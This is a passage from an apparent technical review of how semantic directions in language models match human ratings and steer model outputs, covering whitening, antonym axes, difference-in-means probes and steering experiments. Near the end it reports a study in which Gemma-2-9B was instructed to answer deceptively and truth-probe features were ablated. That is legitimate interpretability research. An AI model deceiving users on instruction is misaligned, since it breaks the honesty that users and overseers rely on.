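In a second experiment, which is possible only with contextual vectors, Lucy and colleagues replaced every occupation with the word "person" and scored that word in its different sentences. The top poles were similar for all occupations, because the activations of "person" have so much in common. Differences emerged only when the researchers compared each group's scores with the typical scores for "person". The scores from sports sentences then moved towards "spry" and "gymnastic", but the results were generally less intuitive than in the first experiment.

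### Whitening

Z-scoring treats each coordinate separately. If two coordinates almost always rise and fall together, they still count twice for the same information. Whitening corrects for this as well. Let **μ** be the average of a large sample of activations and **Σ** their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Whitening replaces an activation **w** with

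$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}}=\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(\mathbf{w}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

After whitening, the sample varies equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. The dot product of two whitened vectors is (**u** − **μ**)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**v** − **μ**), so directions in which the original sample varied a lot count for less.

The drawback of whitening is that it gives more weight to directions with hardly any variation, which are hard to estimate from a limited sample. Godoy Ortiz kept only the 128 or 256 strongest directions for this reason. Whitening also shrank the large differences between concepts and magnified the small ones between wordings, so two free expressions of one idea could end up farther apart than sentences about different ideas. Whether whitening helps an axis match human ratings therefore needs to be measured.

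### Directions for reading and for writing

Park and colleagues give a theoretical reason to whiten. Their account concerns the last step of a language model, where the final activation **λ** meets an "unembedding" vector **γ**(*y*) for each possible next token *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(**λ**·**γ**(*y*)), so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=\boldsymbol{\lambda}\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{queen})-\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{king})\big)$$

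Subtracting the unembedding vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives a direction whose dot product with the activation measures how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king". If other male–female pairs differ in the same direction, the dot product measures gender in general.

A writing direction for gender is one that a researcher can add to the activation to change gender without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. Capitalisation is one such concept, since "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen" all exist. The writing direction must have a positive dot product with the reading direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the reading directions for all these other concepts.

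A concept's reading and writing directions can differ. For example, if the reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation, adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 without changing the capitalisation reading, so (1, −1) is the writing direction for gender. The writing direction for capitalisation is (0, 1), because adding it raises only the capitalisation reading.

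Building a semantic axis by subtraction gives different results depending on which vectors are subtracted. Subtracting unembedding vectors gives a reading direction, while subtracting the activations of two sets of texts that differ only in gender gives a writing direction, here (1, −1). Even when the texts are perfectly matched, an axis built from their activations can still mix concepts when it is used to score items. For example, a change in capitalisation alone, which adds (0, 1), lowers the dot product by 1 although gender is the same.

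Training does not settle the angles between these directions. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix **A**, and every final activation by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged but alters the cosines. Park and colleagues therefore choose a new inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors, like the dot product) under which independent concepts are perpendicular:

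$$\langle\boldsymbol{\gamma},\boldsymbol{\gamma}'\rangle_C=\boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{-1}\,\boldsymbol{\gamma}'$$

The causal inner product equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. It also converts a reading direction into a writing direction by multiplying it by Cov(**γ**)⁻¹. For example, if the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the reading direction (1, 0) becomes the writing direction (1, −1).

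The formula depends on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept barely helps predict an independent one. The theory also does not determine one scaling factor per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing.

In tests on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, differences between word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did, except for the relation between a thing and its part. Adding the writing direction for gender to the model's activations after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word, without making "King" more probable relative to "king".

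Most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2 this was largely true under the ordinary dot product too, but in Gemma-2B only the causal inner product gave this result. Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence, however, and the experiments that changed the next word provide better support. Lee and colleagues' survey notes that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

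All of this applies to the last layer. In the middle layers, where researchers usually look for concept directions, many later layers use the activation in different ways, so no single table of unembedding vectors defines what they use. Whitening these activations by their own covariance follows the same idea, but the proof doesn't cover it. Theory predicts linear structure at the last layer, while experiments find it most clearly in the middle layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

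## Do axes built from antonyms match human ratings inside language models?

Axes built from antonyms match human ratings inside language models, but how closely depends on the scale. Correlations ranged from about 0.3 to above 0.8 in the two main studies. Both studies also found that scales whose human ratings correlate tend to have axes that point in similar directions. Neither tested how much of the match comes from a single good–bad contrast shared by many of the scales.

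### Token embedding tables

In 2025, Kozlowski and colleagues built axes in the token embedding tables of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The human ratings came from an online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, who placed 360 words on scales such as kind–cruel. Each person rated only some of the word and scale pairs, and an average of 24 people rated each pair.

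An embedding table has one vector per token, so the researchers dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens. They also dropped 12 of the survey's 40 scales. For example, ratings on liberal–conservative varied too much, and deserving–undeserving had too few antonym pairs. That left 301 words and 28 scales.

Each axis came from ten antonym pairs, and each word's score was its cosine similarity to the axis. The scores' correlations with average human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but moderately weaker results.

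A few of the rated words probably helped define the axes they were scored on. "Slow" and "calm" are both on the word list and are the obvious pole words for fast–slow and excited–calm. A pole word scores near its own pole by construction. The effect should be small with 301 words, but Kozlowski and colleagues do not report leaving such words out.

Kozlowski and colleagues also measured the effect of whitening, which makes the token vectors vary equally in every direction. It lowered the average correlation with the survey by about 20%, so an average of 0.50 would become 0.40. They conclude that whitening removes overlaps between concepts that also appear in people's judgements. If people associate softness with kindness, for example, separating those two axes makes both match the ratings less closely.

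The result fits that explanation but does not prove it. Whitening also magnifies directions along which tokens hardly vary, which would make every axis noisier if those directions carry little meaning. Whitening only the strongest directions, as Godoy Ortiz did with sentences, would help to separate the two explanations. The result does not contradict Park and colleagues, who whitened vectors to change one concept without disturbing others, because a transformation can work well for that purpose and still be bad for matching human ratings.

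### Middle-layer activations

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) made the comparison in the activations of Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, using ratings from the same survey. Twenty of the survey's scales come from the 1958 study that Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans had compared with books from the 1950s, and newer scales cover social attributes such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. Kozlowski and Boutyline had 32 scales after removing near-duplicates, and they could keep all 360 words because a word that is split into several tokens still produces activations.

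To get a vector for a word, they put it into four short prompts. These were requests to talk about the word, give its associations, say what comes to mind on hearing it, and define it. The definition prompt also included the start of the model's answer, "The word [word] means". They averaged the activations of all tokens in each prompt, then averaged the four results. They made vectors for the pole words in the same way and built each axis from ten antonym pairs. The four prompts performed similarly, and using only the last token's activation gave consistent results.

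Kozlowski and Boutyline took activations from layer 8 of the small model, about 30% of the way through, and from layer 40 of the large one, halfway through. They chose these layers after preliminary tests showed clear semantic structure there, so a layer chosen without such tests might give somewhat worse results.

The correlation was above 0.3 on the weakest scale and above 0.8 on the strongest. The small model did slightly better than the large one. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Both papers chart the correlation for every scale, but neither discusses which scales did best or worst, or why.

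Moving from the embedding table to the middle layers probably improved the match with human ratings. The first paper also tested Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and its results for them were weaker than the 0.3 to 0.7 it found for Gemma. But the two papers used different words and scales, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Neither paper reports how an older word embedding such as GloVe would do on the same survey, so it is unclear whether language models match human ratings any better than older embeddings do.

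### What the correlations mean for ranking words

If scores and ratings both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of *r* puts this share of word pairs in the right order:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The formula's predictions of how many pairs are in the right order agree well with real data. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of their study of everyday objects, reported a median correlation of 0.47 and a median of 65% of pairs in the right order. For that correlation, the formula predicts 66%. For first names on the gender scale, the correlation was 0.94 and 87% of pairs were in the right order, compared with a predicted 89%.

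The same assumption also shows how many of the highest-rated words an axis would find:

| Correlation | Variation in ratings accounted for | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top tenth by rating that is also in the top tenth by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% | 56% |

An axis that correlates with human ratings at 0.3 is useful for comparing large groups of words but nearly useless for comparing two particular words, because it puts two pairs in five in the wrong order. On a list of 360 words, the axis's top 36 would include about eight of the 36 that people rate highest. At a correlation of 0.8, it would still miss 16 of them.

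Kozlowski and colleagues call the correlations strong partly because subjective ratings contain a lot of measurement error, but averaging across people removes most of that error. If two people's ratings on a scale correlate at only 0.2, the average of 24 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.86 by the formula for Cronbach's alpha. An axis that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with that average at √0.86, or 0.93. This much noise would lower a true correlation of 0.32 only to 0.30, so noisy ratings cannot explain the lowest correlations unless people hardly agree on those scales at all.

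In their 2018 version, Grand and colleagues made a larger correction, which raised the median correlation from 0.47 to 0.61. They divided the correlation by the typical correlation between one rater and the average of the others. This corrects too much, because they compared the axis with the average of all the raters, which is more reliable than any single rater's ratings.

The choice of words, by contrast, probably raised the correlations, because the psychologists behind the 1958 list picked words whose ratings varied widely on other questionnaires. A narrower set of words, such as names of professions, would probably give lower correlations, as it does with word embeddings.

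### Angles between axes

Both papers also test whether two axes, such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, point in similar directions when people's ratings on the two scales are correlated.

To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues computed the survey correlation for every pair of scales, which makes 378 pairs for 28 scales. They then computed a matching number for each pair from the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, and measured how well the two sets of numbers agree. They did this in three ways:

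| Number computed from the model for each pair of scales | Correlation with the survey's pattern |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the scores of the 301 survey words | 0.82 |
| Correlation between the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the two axes | 0.76 |

The cosines are the strictest test, because they don't depend on which words are scored. Many were below 0.05, meaning the axes were almost perpendicular, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Kozlowski and Boutyline found similar agreement in the middle layers of both Llama models, using both scores and cosines. Each paper also reports that steering along one axis shifts a model's answers on other scales roughly in proportion to these cosines.

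The scores on two axes can be correlated even when the axes are perpendicular. Let **Σ** be the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If a word's score is its length along the axis, the correlation between scores on axes **a** and **b** is

$$r_{ab}=\frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{a}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{b}}}$$

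Suppose words have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The axes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the top of the fraction is 9 − 1 = 8 and the bottom is 9 + 1 = 10, so the scores correlate at 0.8. Scores on both axes depend mostly on the first coordinate because the words vary more along it. Correlated scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a model links two concepts. The match between cosines and the survey is better evidence because cosines compare the axes directly.

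A match of 0.76 could still arise if the model doesn't capture in detail how the 28 scales relate. For example, the scales might be correlated in the survey only because each partly reflects good versus bad, with a weight of 0.8 for kind–cruel, 0.6 for beautiful–ugly and 0.1 for fast–slow. The correlation between two scales would then be the product of their weights, which is 0.48 for the first two and at most 0.08 for pairs that include fast–slow. If the model's axes contain the good–bad contrast in similar proportions, their cosines will closely follow the survey correlations, even if the scales are otherwise related differently in the model than in people's ratings.

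### A few shared components

Principal component analysis can also find further directions after the strongest one, which shows how many dimensions the scales share. In the survey, as in Osgood's studies, the first three components accounted for most of the variation. The models gave these results:

| What the components summarise | Share of the first three | Share if all axes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
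| Scores of 301 words on 28 axes, Gemma 3 embedding tables | 40% to 55% | 11% |
| Scores of 360 words on 32 axes, Llama activations | above 70% | 9% |
| The 32 axes themselves, Llama 3B | above 45% | 9% |
| The 32 axes themselves, Llama 70B | above 33% | 9% |

Chance correlations among a few hundred words would raise the figures for scores in the last column to around 15%, still far below the results.

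The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks, for the reason given in the two-coordinate example. If activations for words vary mainly along a few directions, scores on almost any set of axes, even axes made from arbitrary words, will reduce to a few components. The figures for the axes themselves are more informative, but comparing them with 9% has a similar weakness, because it assumes that meaningless axes would be perpendicular. Differences between arbitrary words would also line up with the directions in which activations vary most, so 32 meaningless axes would probably exceed 9%, though neither paper reports by how much.

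The content of the components is better evidence that the structure is human-like. In the survey, the first component separates words such as "graceful" and "peace" from "fraud" and "thief". The second runs from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", and the third from "chair" and "box" to "tornado" and "puppies". These three components resemble Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity.

In all three Gemma models, good–bad is the strongest scale in the first component. The second component's strongest scales are blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and it runs from "plain" and "base" to "spicy" and "fiery". Kozlowski and colleagues therefore call it vibrancy, and it does not match potency. The third corresponds roughly to activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other.

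In the middle layers, too, only the first component corresponds closely to the one from the survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore compared the three components as a group, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the mixtures of each set's components that match best. The correlations were high for all three dimensions. This suggests that the models share more with people than the good-bad dimension, although their components divide up the shared structure differently. But with only 32 scales, even the best match between two unrelated sets of three components would have a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

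Work on emotions shows a similar gap between the first component and the rest. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) computed directions for six emotions in models that process images as well as text. The first component had a median correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is. The second matched arousal, or intensity, much less consistently. Across 21 combinations of model and data, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in 14 for valence and in four for arousal. A correlation of 0.90 is not hard to reach with only six emotions, so the difference between the two components is more informative.

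### Valence, arousal and dominance

Emotion researchers often describe feelings by valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an axis for each in six language models. They wanted to control a robot's face while a model writes its reply, without waiting for a separate program to label the emotion.

They took the pole words from a published lexicon of human ratings, choosing the words with the most extreme ratings that are also single tokens. They then averaged the unembedding vectors for each pole and subtracted. With 50 words per pole, the scores of 300 other words had these rank correlations with the lexicon:

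| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The smallest model has the best result for valence. Axes built from Chinese pole words in the same model did about as well for valence and better for the other two dimensions.

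Liu and colleagues also varied the number of pole words from 10 to 80 per pole. All three axes were unstable with few words, improved with more, and levelled off at around 50. The averaging model described earlier predicts this pattern, with the axis's cosine with the intended contrast rising from 0.73 at 10 pairs to 0.92 at 50, but only to 0.95 at 80. Both Kozlowski papers used only ten pairs per axis. That might be too few for some scales, but matched antonyms cancel more irrelevant meaning than two lists of extreme words do, so the figure of 50 doesn't apply directly to them. Levelling off also doesn't rule out an error shared by all the pole words.

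Two features of the design favour high correlations. First, the pole words and the test ratings come from the same lexicon, so the axes were partly built from the kind of data they have to predict. Second, the test set has 100 words for each dimension, grouped by the dimension on which each word stands out most. Few of these words fall near the middle of the dimension they were chosen for, which is where axes do worst.

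A much broader test produced a much weaker result for arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built their axes from activations on short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions. They subtracted the average activation for neutral texts from the average for each emotion, then fitted directions to the model's own valence and arousal ratings of the emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, positions along these directions correlated with those ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The correlations with human ratings of 44,728 English words were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

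Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also scored isolated words and got 0.79 for arousal in a model of the same family and size. However, the two studies used different axes and different words, and a list of nearly 45,000 words includes many that have little to do with emotion. How well an arousal axis matches human ratings thus depends heavily on how researchers build it and which words they score.

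Liu and colleagues also tested whether their valence axis responds to context. They wrote 200 sets of short texts in which the same positive remark follows either good news, making it sincere, or bad news, making it sarcastic. On a scale from −1 to 1, the final token scored 0.19 lower in the sarcastic version, and the main positive word, such as "well", scored 0.22 lower. A table with one score per word could not produce this difference. But the test doesn't show that the axis detects sarcasm, because the bad news alone could lower the scores. In fact, the sarcastic texts scored about the same as texts in which an openly negative remark followed the same bad news.

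### Comparisons with random axes and word frequency

The simplest way to test whether a correlation is better than chance is to shuffle the ratings among the words many times and see what correlations result, as Grand and colleagues did for each of their experiments. The Kozlowski papers do not report this test for their scales, but with 301 words, about 95% of shuffles would give a correlation between −0.11 and 0.11, so even a correlation of 0.3 is very unlikely to be luck.

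Comparing an axis with other axes is a harder test. An axis between unrelated words, such as "cheese" and "Tuesday", might also correlate with ratings of kindness if it lines up with one of the main ways in which words differ. Neither Kozlowski paper reports results for random axes or for axes made from shuffled pole words. Liu and colleagues used random axes to check whether words with similar emotional meanings cluster together, but not for the correlations in the table above.

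*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison with random directions can matter. Radwan and colleagues took a valence direction from a language model's activations on stories about nine emotions, then measured how strongly it appeared in 36 programs trained to recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity. Programs in which it was stronger tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.885. By the usual formula, the probability of such a result by chance is below one in a trillion. But when they repeated the calculation with 1,000 random directions, about 6.5% did at least as well. More accurate programs may simply have clearer signals in many directions.

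Word frequency is another baseline. Erk and Apidianaki tested pole-word axes on Grand and colleagues' objects in BERT and in RoBERTa, a later version of it, using activations from the top four layers. The axes put 64% of pairs in the right order in BERT and 57% in RoBERTa. Random scores put 49% in the right order, and ordering the objects by how common their names are reached 58%, so the RoBERTa axes were no better than frequency. On formality, BERT's axis reached 64% and frequency 63%. These models are old and much smaller than those in the Kozlowski papers, whose strongest correlations are well above anything frequency achieved here. But a correlation of 0.3 on a scale corresponds to about 60% of pairs in the right order, which is close to the result for frequency alone.

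### The good–bad scale

Evaluation dominates both the ratings and the axes, so an axis can match a scale without measuring anything specific to it. People rate cruel things as bad, so a kind–cruel axis that tracked only good and bad would still correlate with ratings of kindness. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the axis still predicts kindness among words that people consider equally good. Neither Kozlowski paper reports this check for any scale, so we don't know how many of the 28 or 32 axes measure more than evaluation.

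Words vary so much along the good–bad direction that it counts for more than other directions. Whitening corrects this, but it doesn't remove the good–bad direction from any axis. *Value Entanglement* (2026) comes closer by reversing the direction for one kind of value, such as morality, inside a model and measuring whether the model's ratings of other kinds still agree with people's.

The best evidence that axes can capture more than good and bad is Liu and colleagues' results on arousal. Exciting things can be pleasant or horrible, so an axis that tracked only valence should do badly on arousal. In the two models for which they report the angles between axes, no two of the three axes had a cosine above 0.2 in absolute value, and the arousal axes still reached 0.67 and 0.83. No comparable evidence exists for scales closer to evaluation, such as kind–cruel or beautiful–ugly.

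## Does the model use the direction that projection finds?

The model often uses the direction to some degree, but how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model's output. Researchers have found directions that detect a concept almost perfectly but have no effect on the output, and others that detect it poorly but still steer. Difference-in-means directions usually steer better than those from trained probes, although both detect concepts about equally well.

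### Adding, removing and swapping

An axis can sort texts by information that no later layer uses. For example, a model's activations on a restaurant review might reveal where the writer grew up, even if that information doesn't affect the model's summary of the review.

Steering tests for an effect. If **h** is an activation and **â** is the direction scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces **h** with

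$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}$$

and lets the later layers continue from there. The number α sets the size of the push as a share of the activation's length. A change in the output shows that later layers respond to the direction, but they might not depend on it. To test that, researchers remove the activation's component along the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. They can also swap in the component from another text, which keeps the push within the range that occurs naturally.

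*Pretty Linear Liars* shows how a very accurate probe can find a direction with no effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. They described each activation by its positions along principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. The weight on a component with variance σ² is then

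$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between positions along the component and the number to be predicted, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is an optional penalty on large weights.

Suppose the model uses a component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and doesn't use another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on them are 0.25 and 10, so it points almost exactly along the unused component. With λ/*n* = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001, and the probe points along the component that the model uses.

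Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. For two people's names, they swapped the component along a direction and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the other person's. For comparison, they trained a direction on the results of such swaps.

| Direction | Squared error in reading birth years (guessing the average gives 1) | Typical miss after a swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
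|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 3.7 decades | 85° |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.25 | 2.7 decades | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 2.5 decades | 0° |

The probe without a penalty predicted birth years best, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. The comparison favoured the penalised probe, because the researchers chose its penalty using swap results. Its small angle to the swap-trained direction is still informative, since unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. Swapping along even the best direction gave only partial control.

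Testing on new examples does not always expose the problem. It did for birth years, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate on new examples as the penalised one, yet steering along its direction had almost no effect.

The formula also implies that, as the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target. If the target is whether a concept is present, this covariance is proportional to the difference in means. A semantic axis computed this way is therefore equivalent to a probe with an extremely strong penalty, so it avoids this particular failure. It still may not be the best direction, because steering in Llama-2-7B got worse again when the penalty was too strong.

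### Steering along antonym axes

The two Kozlowski papers tested their antonym axes by steering. In 2025, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the vectors of single words in the token embedding tables of Gemma 3 models. For example, they pushed the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, then restored its original length. They asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They averaged over ten antonym pairs per scale and over both orders of the answers.

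Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted middle-layer activations by 33% of their length, but only at the tokens of the word being rated. They did not shift the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so the shift could affect the answer only if later layers carried it from the word to that last token.

In both papers, the spillover was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes, as it should be if later layers read each scale along its own axis. A push along **â** moves a word along another axis **b̂** by

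$$\alpha\,\|\mathbf{w}\|\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, pushing a word's vector along one by 35% of its length also moves it along the other by about 10% of its length. In the smallest Gemma model, spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes, enough to raise the probability of "kind" from 50% to 60%. The effects were smaller in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but still clearly varied with the cosines.

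Steering was also about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, both on the scale being steered and on the others. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, and that its concepts aren't necessarily more separate.

The tenfold difference between the Llama models could partly reflect more confident answers from the large model, because Kozlowski and Boutyline give it in percentage points. A push that raises a probability from 50% to 60% would raise one of 99% only to 99.3% if it added the same amount to the log odds. They found this problem in a small Qwen model, where many spillovers looked close to zero in percentage points but not in log odds.

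The choice of layer may also matter. They pushed each model at the layer where they had built its axes, which comes relatively later in the large model. By then, more information about the word may already have reached later tokens, where the push can't change it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the pushes in Gemma came before the first layer and still had less effect in larger models.

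### Do associations between pole words explain the spillover?

The beautiful–ugly axis is built from vectors for words like "beautiful", so pushing "winter" along it may have much the same effect as writing "beautiful winter" in the prompt. The model might then call winter kind because "beautiful" and "kind" appear in similar texts. This would also produce more spillover between axes with higher cosine similarity, since pole words with similar associations give axes that point in similar directions.

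The experiments rule out some simpler explanations. The pushes don't just damage the model, because equally large pushes along nearly perpendicular axes had little effect on the same scale. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment, the pushes also don't directly make a pole word more likely as the next token, because the experiment leaves the last token unchanged.

Neither result rules out associations between pole words. Neither paper reports steering with random directions or with axes made from arbitrary words, or removing an axis to see whether the model's ratings get worse. One useful test would be whether writing the adjective into the prompt changes the ratings in the same pattern. Another would be to build the axis from descriptions of beautiful and ugly things that contain none of the pole words.

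The spillover results are good evidence that later layers respond predictably to these directions, but weaker evidence that the model uses a beauty direction when it rates an unmodified word.

### Difference in means and trained probes

In an early study, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared differences in means with probes trained by logistic regression, the usual method for sorting examples into two groups. They built directions from true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam," then added or subtracted each direction while LLaMA-2 models labeled statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false.

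In the table below, a score of 0 means that steering had no effect. A score of 1 means that the steered model labeled false statements as true with as much confidence as it labeled true ones, or the reverse.

| Texts used to build the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
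| Statements about cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

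In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means steered far better than logistic regression, even though both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the larger model, where logistic regression sometimes steered better.

Marks and Tegmark explain the gap by features that overlap with truth. If **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ are the average activations for true and false statements, and **Σ** describes how activations vary around those averages, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction

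$$\mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+-\boldsymbol{\mu}_-)$$

provided that true and false statements vary in the same way. Multiplying by **Σ**⁻¹ tilts the direction away from overlapping features, which helps classification. But as with whitening, it also magnifies directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model may not use those.

The size of the pushes probably also contributed to the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score. If a probe's direction is at an angle θ to the difference in means **d**, its push has length ‖**d**‖cos θ. At 80°, the push would be only 17% as long as the push along **d**.

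The last two rows of the table show that a direction can steer the model well but classify statements badly. Marks and Tegmark built these directions from non-factual text that ended in either a very probable or a less probable word. On some sets of statements, these directions classified truth worse than chance. The difference-in-means direction still steered the model, perhaps because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) for statements about Spanish words. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept it is named after.

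*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. It measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

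Some of the directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

| How the direction was found | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
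| Trained only to make texts with the concept more probable | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main component of differences between random pairs of texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means and the trained probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. Steering strength is a less likely explanation here, because Wu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each method and concept.

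Neither method steered well in absolute terms. A response that gets at least 1 on all three ratings has an overall score of at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of responses did this, compared with at most 10% for the trained probe. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

The detection scores are also weaker evidence about the model than they seem. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached 0.914. Many of these concepts are evidently easy to detect from vocabulary, so a direction could detect them without capturing anything beyond it.

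The rankings of these methods may depend on the test. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that trained linear probes were the most accurate at classifying true and false statements, and that the difference in means was reasonably accurate. Choosing by accuracy alone would favor the trained probe, although the difference in means was usually better at steering.

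### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe into smaller parts. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

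Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The shared features were bound to do well, because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%. The more useful finding is that most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not among those that most affected the answer.

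In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. The removal seems to have made the model more likely to answer "False" whatever the statement, so the flips also don't show that its assessment of the facts changed.

### A language axis under causal test

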